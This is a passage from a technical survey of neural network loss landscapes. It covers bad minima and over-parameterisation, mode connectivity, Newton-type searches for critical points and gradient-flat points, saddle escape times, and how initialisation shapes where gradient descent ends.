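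Sun and colleagues report a theorem that rules out bad basins when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. It holds for any continuous activation function and any loss that is convex in the output. For most activation functions the argument is short. The last hidden layer's outputs form a matrix with one row per training example. If the rows are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits every example exactly. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, it falls along the straight line to that choice. If the rows are not independent, an arbitrarily small change in the earlier weights makes them so. Every point is therefore arbitrarily close to the start of a path along which the loss falls to zero. A bad basin would be surrounded by higher loss, which such a path starting near its lowest point could not cross, so the basin cannot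 exist.

This allows flat bad minima like the one above, so Ding, Li and Sun's result is consistent with the theorem. The segments of minima created by unit splitting also have paths to lower loss, for a similar reason. Moving along the line to $s=0$ makes one copy's outgoing weight zero. Its incoming weights can then change without affecting the loss, and for most new values the gradient with respect to its outgoing weight is nonzero, so the loss can fall. Gradient descent doesn't always follow such a path, however. The gradient is zero on the shelf itself, so a run that lands exactly there doesn't move.

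The width condition matters because, with one unit fewer than there are examples, some data sets and activation functions give a bad minimum that is strictly lower than all nearby points. No width meets the condition in Safran and Shamir's model, because the loss there averages over infinitely many inputs. The bad minima in their model have positive curvature in every direction. Deep linear networks have no bad minima at any width, but only because they cannot represent a non-linear function.

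### The surface of global minima

The best fits of an over-parameterised network also form a surface rather than isolated points. Cooper (2018) shows this in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* by counting dimensions. With $N$ weights and $m$ training examples, a perfect fit must satisfy one equation per example, and each equation typically removes one dimension. The perfect fits, if any exist, therefore form a smooth surface of dimension $N-m$. For the two-weight network, this surface has dimension $2-1=1$ and is the curve $ab=1$. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, it has 950,000 dimensions. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and a single output, and the data may need an arbitrarily small change for it to hold.

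At a typical point on this surface, the Hessian has $m$ positive eigenvalues and $N-m$ zero ones. The fraction of weight settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks like $\varepsilon^{m/2}$ as $\varepsilon \to 0$. Adding examples makes such low loss rarer among random weight settings, but adding weights does not change the exponent. For still wider networks, in which every layer has more units than there are examples, Cooper's 2020 paper proves that no local minimum, good or bad, is isolated.

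All the points on the surface have zero training loss, but they can behave differently on new data. Fukumizu and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units to fit ten noisy examples exactly, added inactive units, and then slightly perturbed all the weights. The error on new data grew with the number of added units in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, because small changes to an inactive ReLU unit often have no effect.

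Perfect fits are often connected, but not in the two-weight network, where any path from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ crosses a point where $ab=0$ and the loss is at least 1/2. A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$, and $a_2b_2$ can start at zero and vary to keep the sum at 1 while the first unit's weights change sign.

1. Raise $b_2$ to 1, which has no effect while $a_2=0$.
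2. Lower $a_1$ from 1 to 0 while raising $a_2$ from 0 to 1, so that the sum stays at 1.
3. Move $b_1$ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while $a_1=0$.
4. Lower $a_1$ to −1 while lowering $a_2$ to 0, then return $b_2$ to 0.

The loss is zero throughout. Şimşek and colleagues use the same moves in their proof that one spare unit per layer is enough.

Experiments on large networks found something similar, which goes by the name of mode connectivity. Sun and colleagues describe the work of two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler. Garipov's group trained a 164-layer image classifier from different random starts. On the flat plane through three of the resulting solutions, each sat in its own low region with higher loss between them. The researchers then looked for a curved path between two solutions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

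$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\psi+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

and trained the single bend point $\psi$ to make the average loss along the path as small as possible. The loss on the finished path was nearly constant. A straight line between two good solutions can therefore cross high ground even when an easy route exists. The two-weight network shows this on a small scale: the midpoint between $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ has a loss of about 0.16, although the curve $ab=1$ joins them at zero loss. In the image classifier, both end points came from training. The experiment therefore shows that solutions typical of the basin measure are connected, and it leaves open whether perfect fits that training never reaches are connected to them too.

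## How critical points are searched for, and why the samples are biased

Most of the critical points in the previous section were constructed on paper. To learn what kinds a given network has, and in what proportions, researchers have to search its loss surface by computer. Finding every critical point is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, so they work with a sample. They choose starting points and run an algorithm that moves from each one to a critical point, and either the choice or the algorithm can bias the sample.

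### Moving to a critical point

Gradient descent moves away from saddles, so it can't be used to find them. One alternative, gradient-norm minimisation, replaces the loss with half the squared length of its gradient,

$$G(\theta)=\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ is zero at the critical points of $L$ and positive everywhere else, so a descent on $G$ can end at a saddle as easily as at a minimum. The gradient of $G$ is $H\nabla L$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$, so each step moves a short distance in the direction $-H\nabla L$. Chemists introduced the method in the 1970s, and two groups of physicists reinvented it in 2000. According to Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Pennington and Bahri apparently reinvented it again before using it for neural networks.

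Newton's method treats $\nabla L=0$ as a system of equations to solve. After a small step $p$, the gradient is approximately $\nabla L+Hp$. Setting this to zero gives the step

$$p=-H^{-1}\nabla L .$$

For the equation $\theta^2=2$, the same idea gives the ancient method for finding square roots, which replaces each guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Close to a solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with every step.

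*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) explains why Newton's method is attracted to saddles. This attraction makes the method useful for finding critical points, though it is a defect in training. Suppose the current point is displaced by $v$ from a critical point along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The slope there is $\lambda v$, so gradient descent moves by $-\eta\lambda v$, which is towards the critical point if $\lambda$ is positive and away from it if $\lambda$ is negative. Newton's method divides the slope by $\lambda$ and moves by $-v$, straight to the critical point whatever the sign of $\lambda$. In the two-weight network, one Newton step from $(0.2,0.1)$ leads to about $(-0.009,-0.004)$, almost exactly to the saddle, and raises the loss from 0.48 to 0.50.

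Far from a critical point, Newton steps can be much too long. In Frye's example, the function $|\theta|^{3/2}$, the method starts at $-1$ and jumps between $-1$ and $1$ forever, although the minimum is at 0. Practical versions control the step length in one of two ways.

Damped Newton solves $(H+\gamma I)\,p=-\nabla L$ for several values of $\gamma$, such as five between 1 and 0.0001, and takes the step that leads to the smallest gradient. Adding $\gamma$ to every eigenvalue shortens the steps on a bowl-shaped surface, where no eigenvalue is negative. Frye points out that this works badly at saddles. If one eigenvalue is −0.1 and $\gamma=0.1$, their sum is zero, and the step has no finite length.

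Newton-MR, short for "minimum residual", comes from a 2018 paper by Roosta and colleagues, who proposed it for optimisation. It works as follows:

1. Find the step $p$ that makes $\lVert\nabla L+Hp\rVert$ as small as possible. If several steps do equally well, take the shortest. This works even when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no inverse.
2. Try the full step. If it doesn't reduce the gradient norm enough, try shorter steps in the same direction.
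3. Move, and repeat until no step length helps or the iterations run out.

No computer search reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so researchers count the point where a search ends as critical if its squared gradient norm is below some cutoff.

### Starting from training runs

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the index of a network's critical points rises with the loss, as it does in Gaussian random fields. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, both shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels.

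For MNIST, they ran 200 Newton searches on a small network. Half started from points on 20 training runs, each point taken after a random number of passes through the data between 0 and 20, with a little random noise added to the weights. The other half started near weights drawn uniformly from a unit cube. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 three-layer tanh networks for between 10 and 300 passes, saved the weights after each pass, and ran Newton's method from points along these training runs.

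Dauphin and colleagues plotted index against training error, and for both data sets the end points lay close to a rising curve, with more negative eigenvalues at higher error. The distribution of eigenvalues shifted towards negative values as the error rose, though it did not follow the semicircle law and many eigenvalues were close to zero. The curve became the main experimental evidence for the claim that neural networks have no bad local minima, because it reaches index 0 only at low loss.

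Dauphin and colleagues also argued that saddles, not bad minima, slow training down. Their "saddle-free" Newton method divides the slope along each eigenvector by $|\lambda|$ instead of $\lambda$, and so moves away from saddles. On an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a squared error of 1.0, and the new method continued from there to 0.57. This shows that the stall was not at a bad minimum with no way down nearby, but not that there was a saddle close by, because any long, gentle slope could have the same effect.

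Pennington and Bahri also took their starting points from training runs, but spread them evenly over loss values instead of iterations. The two rules can give very different samples. If training lasts 10,000 iterations, and the loss falls from 10 to 1 in the first 100 and from 1 to 0 in the rest, sampling uniformly over iterations takes 1% of the starting points from those first 100 iterations, while sampling uniformly over loss values takes 90%.

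Besides the 3/2 power law, Pennington and Bahri found that the loss of the minima was close to $\frac12(1-\phi)^2$ in a task that required the network to memorise its data, where $\phi$ is the ratio of weights to examples. This gives 0.125 at $\phi=1/2$, whereas the model's formula for the critical loss gives 0.011. Some of this gap may come from a difference in units, because the model fixes the scale of one part of the Hessian. Both formulas reach zero at $\phi=1$. Pennington and Bahri left explaining the simpler formula as an open problem.

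### A test with known answers

Neither experiment's sample could be compared with the true set of critical points. Frye and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 with their linear autoencoder, whose 2,517 classes of critical points are all known. They trained the network ten times, took 15 starting points from each run, evenly spread in loss, and ran each algorithm from all 150. They accepted an end point if its squared gradient norm was below $10^{-10}$.

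All three algorithms found real critical points, and none ended at a point with a combination of loss and index that no true critical point has. But gradient-norm minimisation got stuck in 62.7% of its runs, at local minima where $G$ was above zero. Its successful runs needed about a hundred times as many iterations as the Newton methods. Newton-MR took a median of 221 iterations and damped Newton 430, and each damped Newton iteration took nearly four times as long as a Newton-MR iteration.

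The cutoff for accepting a point as critical also mattered. At $10^{-6}$, which Pennington and Bahri had used, the loss and index of the accepted points did not match those of true critical points, and the errors were larger at low loss. At $10^{-10}$, the loss and index matched. Dauphin and colleagues did not report a cutoff.

The curve kept its overall shape even with a loose cutoff. Frye and colleagues then skipped the search and plotted the loss and index of its starting points. These were ordinary points on the training path, where the gradient was not close to zero, yet they gave the same kind of curve that the two earlier papers had reported. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that a search has found critical points.

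For squared error, the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature is proportional to the errors, so negative curvature should become rarer as the fit improves, whether or not the gradient is zero.

### Measuring the bias

Frye and colleagues searched for critical points with Newton-MR, counted how often the points they found kept each of the data's 16 principal directions, and calculated the entropy of these frequencies, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. A uniform draw over the classes would keep all 16 directions equally often, which gives the maximum entropy of 4 bits. An entropy of $h$ bits equals that of $2^h$ equally common directions.

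| Starting points | Entropy in bits | Equally common directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal uniform draw over classes | 4.00 | 16 |
| Uniform over height, with noise | 3.34 | 10.1 |
| Uniform over height | 3.05 | 8.3 |
| Uniform over iterations, with noise | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| Uniform over iterations | 2.22 | 4.7 |

All four samples favoured the directions with the largest variances, and therefore critical points with low loss. Sampling over iterations was the most biased, probably because training spends most of its time near the end of its path. After all 10,000 iterations, the loss was within $5\times10^{-6}$ of the global minimum. Each training run also favoured its own subset of the other directions, perhaps because its path passed close to certain saddles.

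Dauphin and colleagues had added noise to reduce this kind of bias. In the linear autoencoder, noise of the right size helped a little and a smaller amount made no difference. A larger amount strengthened the preference for low-loss critical points, even though it raised the loss of the starting points. Frye and colleagues had no explanation for this effect, though Newton's method doesn't always end at a critical point with a loss similar to its starting point's.

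These samples thus fall between the counting measure and the basin measure. They include saddles, where training almost never ends, but over-represent those near training paths. Frye and colleagues note that this bias matters less if the aim is to study only the parts of the surface that training passes through.

### Gradient-flat points

Gradient-norm minimisation got stuck at points where the Hessian maps a non-zero gradient to zero. The gradient of $G$ is $H\nabla L$, so it is zero at these points as well as at critical points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call them gradient-flat points in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. The loss still has a slope there, but it has no curvature along the gradient, so to second order it changes linearly in that direction. Newton-MR also stops at these points, because no step $p$ makes the norm of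 $\nabla L+Hp$ smaller than that of $\nabla L$, and the method takes the shortest minimising step, which has length zero.

Even the two-weight network has gradient-flat points. At $a=b=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ the gradient is about $(-0.385,-0.385)$, and the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & -1/3\\ -1/3 & 1/3\end{pmatrix},$$

which maps any vector with two equal entries to zero. The only other such point is its mirror image, with both signs flipped. Neither traps a search, because moving along the line $a=b$ in either direction makes the gradient smaller.

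Frye and colleagues constructed a function with a gradient-flat point that does trap searches:

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x+0.9y^4+5y^2+40 .$$

The slope in the $x$ direction is $x^3-6x+9=(x+3)(x^2-3x+3)$. The second factor is never zero, so the only critical point is the minimum at $x=-3$, $y=0$. The curvature in the $x$ direction is $3x^2-6$, which is zero at $x=\pm\sqrt2$. At $x=\sqrt2$, $y=0$, the slope is $9-4\sqrt2\approx3.34$, its lowest value nearby, so the gradient norm has a local minimum there.

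Plain Newton steps from $x=3$, $y=0$ go to 2.14 and then to 1.37, just past $\sqrt2$. The curvature there is slightly negative, and the next step jumps to about 11.2. Newton-MR would reject that step because it makes the gradient far larger, and would try shorter steps, which bring it closer to $\sqrt2$. In the experiments, runs that approached this point oscillated and converged slowly. The line $x=-\sqrt2$ roughly separates the starting points that lead to $x=\sqrt2$ from those that lead to the minimum, though a few runs that started on the $\sqrt2$ side took a long step across the line and reached the minimum.

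Frye and colleagues cite earlier work in chemical physics by Doye and Wales (2002), which showed that gradient-norm minimisation finds more of these false solutions than true ones on some molecular energy surfaces.

### Searches on non-linear networks

When Frye and colleagues gave their autoencoder non-linear units, Newton-MR no longer converged as it had in the linear case. To find out whether gradient-flat points were responsible, they measured how well each Newton step $p$ solved its equation:

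$$r=\frac{\lVert Hp+\nabla L\rVert}{\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert+\lVert\nabla L\rVert}.$$

This is 0 for an exact solution and 1 when the best step is zero. They counted a point as gradient-flat if $r$ was above 0.9 and nearly all the remaining error was in directions that the Hessian maps to zero.

Their main test was an autoencoder with two hidden layers of 8 and 16 smooth non-linear units, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Starting points came from training runs and were spread evenly over height. Of 100 searches with 500 iterations each,

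- 14% ended below the $10^{-10}$ cutoff, so probably at critical points;
- 28% ended in gradient-flat regions above the cutoff;
- the remaining 58% ended at points that were neither.

In 99 of the 100 searches, $r$ reached at least 0.5 at some point, and in 89 it exceeded 0.9. One search ended in a gradient-flat region with a squared gradient norm of $2\times10^{-5}$. This could easily be mistaken for convergence because it is smaller than any value seen during training, but it is 200,000 times the cutoff.

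The gradient-flat and unconverged points again lay on a rising curve of index against loss, like the one in the earlier papers. The likely critical points were off this curve, and all had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero and a low but nonzero index. If the curve described this network's critical points, a loss that high should have come with a high index.

A classifier trained on the same digits gave similar results. About 90% of its searches reached a point with $r$ above 0.9, though fewer ended at one.

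The third network was over-parameterised, with 1,160 weights for 50 images of zeros and ones with shuffled labels, and it could learn nearly all the labels. One of the searches found a bad local minimum, with index 0 and a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the loss of a network that gives both classes a probability of one half. Frye and colleagues take this as confirmation of proofs that such minima exist, but it may be only the point where all the weights are zero. In a network like this one, with three layers of weights and no biases, any penalty on large weights makes that point a local minimum, as in the networks for XOR.

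### What remains of the earlier evidence

Frye's thesis, which includes both studies, began as an attempt to extend the work of Dauphin and colleagues and of Pennington and Bahri to larger networks. The first attempts to reproduce their results failed because the gradient norm did not fall far enough. Frye concludes that the two famous results "need an asterisk", because the points they found appear to be gradient-flat and not critical.

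The case is circumstantial because the thesis does not re-examine the original points. Pennington and Bahri's cutoff of $10^{-6}$ lies in the middle of the gradient norms that Frye and colleagues saw at gradient-flat and unconverged points, so some of Pennington and Bahri's points were probably gradient-flat or unconverged. Dauphin and colleagues gave too few details to replicate their work exactly, but their saddle-free method seems to have stopped at a gradient norm of about 1, only ten times smaller than the values during training. If their searches for critical points stopped at similar values, they had not converged either. A damped Newton method like theirs also performed poorly when Frye and colleagues tried it on a non-linear network, and Coetzee and Stonick had reported earlier that Newton's method often failed to converge on XOR.

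The rising curve therefore describes the regions that training passes through, and may or may not describe the critical points. It does not show that bad minima are rare, because searches that start from training paths and favour low-loss points are unlikely to find them. The new experiments do not show that bad minima are common either. Frye and colleagues consider it possible that bad minima exist but ordinary initialisation and training avoid them.

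All of these networks are tiny. Adding weights generally gives the Hessian more eigenvalues near zero, so Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be even more common in large networks. If this extrapolation is right, Newton-type searches will work worst on the networks that people most want to understand.

### Searching for saddles with flat directions

Homotopy methods are not attracted to gradient-flat points, but a singular Hessian can turn the path they follow into a surface. Adding a weight penalty prevents this but changes the loss.

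High-index saddle dynamics needs no penalty. The user chooses an index $k$, and the method climbs along the $k$ directions with the lowest curvature while descending along all the others:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\beta\Big(I-2\sum_{p=1}^{k}v_pv_p^\top\Big)\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the Hessian eigenvectors with the $k$ lowest eigenvalues. The algorithm recalculates these eigenvectors after each step. Subtracting twice the gradient's projection onto them reverses the gradient along those directions. Near the saddle of the two-weight network, a search with $k=1$ reverses the gradient along $a=b$, the direction along which gradient descent would escape, so the search moves toward the saddle.

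The method's derivation assumes that the saddle has no zero eigenvalues. This is rarely true of wide networks, but users found that the method often worked anyway. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove why in *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds*. They assume that saddles with $s$ negative and $m$ zero eigenvalues form a smooth $m$-dimensional surface. From a starting point close enough to this surface, the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step if the method climbs in $k$ directions, for any $k$ from $s$ to $s+m$. Any such $k$ works because the zero eigenvalues belong to directions along the surface. The loss hardly changes in those directions, so it makes little difference whether the method climbs or descends there.

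They tested this on a network of six tanh units with 18 weights, fitted to 15 examples from a two-unit network. They split units to construct a five-dimensional surface of saddles, each with five negative, five zero and eight positive eigenvalues. Searches with every $k$ from 5 to 10 converged to this surface at similar rates. The basic method was slow, but adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, reduced the gradient norm to $10^{-15}$ in about 5,000 steps. The squared norm was therefore $10^{-30}$, far below the cutoff that Frye and colleagues' searches usually failed to reach.

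Luo and colleagues started every search from the same point, reached by a small random displacement from a saddle they had constructed. The proof also covers only starting points near the surface. It is still unknown how often the method would reach saddles from an arbitrary point, and which ones. A user must also guess a suitable $k$ in advance, so the proportion of saddles of each index in a sample would depend partly on the user's choices.

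## Where gradient descent ends up from a random start

The searches in the previous section look for saddles. Gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, but it can spend a very long time near one or end at a bad minimum. How often either happens depends on the distribution of starting points.

### Why gradient descent misses strict saddles

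A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved the following. Suppose that the loss has continuous second derivatives and that its gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance moved. Draw the start from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and use a fixed step size $\eta<1/\Lambda$. Then for every strict saddle $\theta^*$,

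$$\Pr\Big(\lim_{t\to\infty}\theta_t=\theta^*\Big)=0 .$$

Gradient descent on the function $\frac12\sum_i\lambda_ix_i^2$, whose only critical point is the origin, is a simple example. Each step with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. For small $\eta$, this factor is between 0 and 1 if $\lambda_i$ is positive and above 1 if $\lambda_i$ is negative. A run therefore converges to the origin only if it starts with $x_i=0$ for every negative $\lambda_i$, and the set of such starting points has zero volume if any $\lambda_i$ is negative.

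The proof extends this to curved surfaces:

1. Near a strict saddle, the stable manifold theorem from the study of dynamical systems gives a smooth surface that contains every point from which gradient descent stays nearby forever. It has fewer dimensions than the weight space, so it has no volume.
2. A run that converges to the saddle must eventually stay near it, so from some step onwards the run lies on this surface.
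3. The possible starts are therefore the points that some number $k$ of steps carries onto the surface. When $\eta<1/\Lambda$, a single step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Such maps take sets without volume to sets without volume, so the starts for each $k$ have none.
4. Taking all values of $k$ together adds up countably many sets without volume, which still gives none.

Step 3 fails for larger step sizes. In a quadratic bowl with curvature $\lambda$, a step size of exactly $1/\lambda$ moves every starting point to the minimum in one update, so a set with positive volume can collapse to a single point.

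In the two-weight network, the surface is the line $a=-b$. The first theorem does not strictly apply there, because the gradient of that loss can change arbitrarily fast far from the origin. The theorem also covers only single saddles or countable sets of them, whereas unit splitting produces whole lines and planes of saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed both restrictions. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extended the result to step sizes that vary during training, and used it to show that in linear networks of any depth, gradient descent from almost every start in a suitable region converges to weights whose product is the best matrix of some fixed rank.

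That fixed rank can be lower than the network allows, because the theorems don't cover degenerate saddles. On $x^3$, gradient descent from any small positive start converges to 0, although the function keeps falling for negative $x$. Half of the starts near 0 therefore get stuck there. Lee and colleagues note that some condition on the Hessian is unavoidable, because deciding whether a highly degenerate point is a local minimum is computationally intractable in the worst case. The theorems also don't rule out convergence to bad minima, where up to 94% of the runs in Safran and Shamir's experiments ended.

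### How long an escape takes

Suppose the curvature along the escape direction is $-g$, and the run passes the saddle at an offset $d$ in that direction. Under gradient flow the offset $u$ obeys $\dot u=gu$, so $u=de^{gt}$, and it reaches 1 after a time

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/d)}{g}.$$

Gradient descent needs about $t/\eta$ steps to escape. The escape time $t$ grows only logarithmically as $d$ shrinks, so it is short unless $d$ is extremely small or $g$ is close to zero. If $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average escape time is $1/g$, and the chance that it exceeds $10/g$ is $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000.

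Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, use the example $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with a step size of 1/4. Each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5, so escaping the saddle point, taken here as $|x_2|$ exceeding 1, takes 12 steps if $x_2$ starts at 0.01 and 35 steps if it starts at one millionth.

A series of saddles can take much longer to escape than a single one, because while a run escapes one saddle, its offset in the direction it will need for the next may be shrinking. Suppose a run must escape along several directions in turn. Every offset starts at 0.1, and at each step the offset in the current escape direction grows by a factor of 1.5 while all later offsets halve. The first escape takes 6 steps, which shrinks the second offset to 0.0016. The second escape then takes 16 steps, and the next three take 44, 119 and 322.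 Each escape takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about 47,000 steps.

Du and colleagues built a smooth function of $n$ variables with $2^n$ equivalent minima. From a uniform random start in the cube $[-1,1]^n$, gradient descent passes $n$ saddles before it reaches a minimum, and the number of steps grows exponentially with $n$. They prove the same for Gaussian starts. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of only two variables on which gradient descent is also exponentially slow.

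Adding noise removes this problem. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analyse a version of gradient descent that jumps to a random point in a small ball around the current one when the gradient is small and it has not added noise recently. The points from which descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle's stable surface, so a random jump almost always lands outside it. In the example above, if each jump restores an offset of 0.001, every escape takes 18 steps, however many saddles came before.

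The algorithm is guaranteed to find a point with a gradient norm of at most $\varepsilon$ and no curvature below $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$, where $\rho$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. In an earlier analysis by Ge and colleagues, it grew at least as the fourth power of the number of weights. For a version that uses random batches of examples, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the steps by 16 instead of 4.

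Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has noise of its own, but Lee and colleagues point out that this noise is often too weak in some directions for the early proofs to apply. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues also doesn't ensure escape from a degenerate saddle. At the origin of the network with loss $\frac12(abc-1)^2$, the gradient and all the curvatures are zero, so the saddle itself meets the guarantee's condition for success. If all three weights start at $d$, their common value $u$ obeys $\dot u\approx u^2$ near the origin, and they take a time of about $1/d$ to leave. For $d=0.01$ that is about 100, compared with 4.6 in the two-weight network. With a fourth weight it is about 5,000.

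### The scale of the starting weights

Standard training starts from Gaussian weights with a carefully chosen standard deviation $\sigma$. In high dimensions, the vector of these weights has a nearly fixed length. With a million weights and $\sigma=0.05$, the length is 50, give or take about 0.035, so the starting points lie on a thin shell around the origin. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the shell's radius, so the two shells have practically no overlap.

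Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, measured the curvature of the loss at random points at different distances from the origin. The full Hessian was too large, so they computed second derivatives only within random low-dimensional planes through each point. In a thick, hollow shell, the Goldilocks zone, the loss curved upwards in the great majority of random directions. The two most common recipes for choosing $\sigma$, Xavier and He initialisation, put the weights inside this shell. They found the shell in fully connected networks of various widths and depths, with ReLU and tanh units, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a similar effect in convolutional networks.

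Most random directions can curve upwards even when nearly half of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. The curvature in a random direction is a weighted average of all $D$ eigenvalues. Its mean is $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/D$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt2\,\lVert H\rVert/D$, where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\lVert H\rVert$ is 3, the mean lies 2.1 standard deviations above zero, and about 98% of random directions curve upwards. With 10,000 normally distributed eigenvalues, a ratio of 3 requires only 51% of them to be positive, so the loss can still curve downwards along thousands of eigenvectors.

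To test whether the shell matters for training, Fort and Scherlis trained networks whose weights could move only within a random plane. Planes that started inside the shell or closer to the origin, which also cross the shell, did well. Planes that started further out miss the shell and did worse. Confining the weights to a sphere instead gave poor results at both small and large radii. They also drew several starting points and kept those with a high $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\lVert H\rVert$, which made training on MNIST significantly faster. These results support a link between curvature and easy training, but most come from networks that could use only a small fraction of their degrees of freedom.

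*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) gives a possible reason for the outer edge of the zone. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the part of the Hessian that cannot be negative contains factors of the form $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to a class. Very large weights make the network confident even before training, which pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. The factor then shrinks towards 0, from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Sampling weights uniformly from a large cube would therefore produce mostly confident, untrained networks, far from where training starts.

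### Starts that lead to bad perfect fits

The start can also determine which of many perfect fits training reaches. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, constructed starts that lead to solutions that generalise badly. They copied each training image several times, blanked out a random part of each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them all. They then began ordinary training on the correct labels from that network's weights. Constructing such a start requires the training images but not their true labels.

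For an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, plain stochastic gradient descent reached 100% accuracy on the training set from both kinds of start, but the results on new images were very different:

| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
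| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With the penalty and the altered images | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Liu and colleagues tested four architectures on four data sets and found that accuracy fell by as much as 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Combining the usual training aids nearly closed the gap.

Their distance measurements, which divide the distance between two sets of weights by the length of the second, help explain the difference. Plain training moved the 18-layer network by 0.95 from a random start but by only 0.21 from the memorised start, just far enough to fit the correct labels. The resulting bad solution was 0.88 from the original random weights, about as close as the good solution. Random starts avoid these nearby bad solutions because the path downhill leads elsewhere. The experiment does not estimate how often a random start would reach a bad perfect fit, but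 it shows that the basin measure depends heavily on the distribution of starts.

### When one random start is enough

A few theorems give a probability that training avoids bad minima, meaning those with a high training loss. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) considers a ReLU network whose output weights are fixed at +1 and −1, trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. The loss on an example is zero once the network classifies it correctly by a margin of at least 1. For any such data set and any width, there is a bad minimum where all units are off for at least half of the examples and the network classifies the rest correctly by a margin above 1. Small changes in the weights therefore don't change the loss. Yet in one constructed case, stochastic gradient descent with high probability ends at a local minimum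 if the network is small and at a global minimum if it is large. Both networks have bad minima, so the existence of bad minima alone cannot predict where training ends.

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one input, one hidden layer of $h$ units and one output. They choose the weights at random and then keep them fixed, so that training changes only the biases. The function to learn must be increasing, and for ReLU units its slope must increase too. Even this restricted loss surface has many bad minima. Under gradient flow from a single random start, the loss after time $t$ is at most

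$$c\,h^{-\kappa}+\frac{C}{t}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $\kappa$ and a random number $C$, with probability at least $1-c\,h^{-\kappa}$. Wider networks are therefore both more likely to succeed and closer to a perfect fit.

The proof depends on an unusual starting distribution, in which the typical size of the input weights grows faster than $h^{2.75}$ and that of the output weights shrinks with $h$. Ibragimov and colleagues also simulated training all the weights in networks with up to five layers, including the input and output layers. They concluded that training usually ends at a critical point with loss slightly above the global minimum. They expect the same explanation to hold for deep networks in practice, but Safran and Shamir's failure rates show that it cannot hold for every network and task.

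### Success among exponentially many bad minima

*Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) studies the spiked matrix-tensor model, an estimation problem rather than a neural network, in which researchers can calculate both the number of bad minima and the path of gradient flow. The task is to recover a hidden direction $\sigma^*$ in $N$ dimensions from two noisy data sets. One is a matrix with entries proportional to $\sigma^*_i\sigma^*_j$ plus noise of variance $\Delta_2$, and the other is an array with $p$ indices and entries proportional to products of $p$ components of $\sigma^*$ plus noise of variance $\Delta_p$. The matrix gives a simple loss surface, while the array gives a rugged one like that of a spin glass. Gradient flow moves on a sphere from a uniformly random start, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to $\sigma^*$.

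At a critical point perpendicular to $\sigma^*$, the Hessian is proportional to

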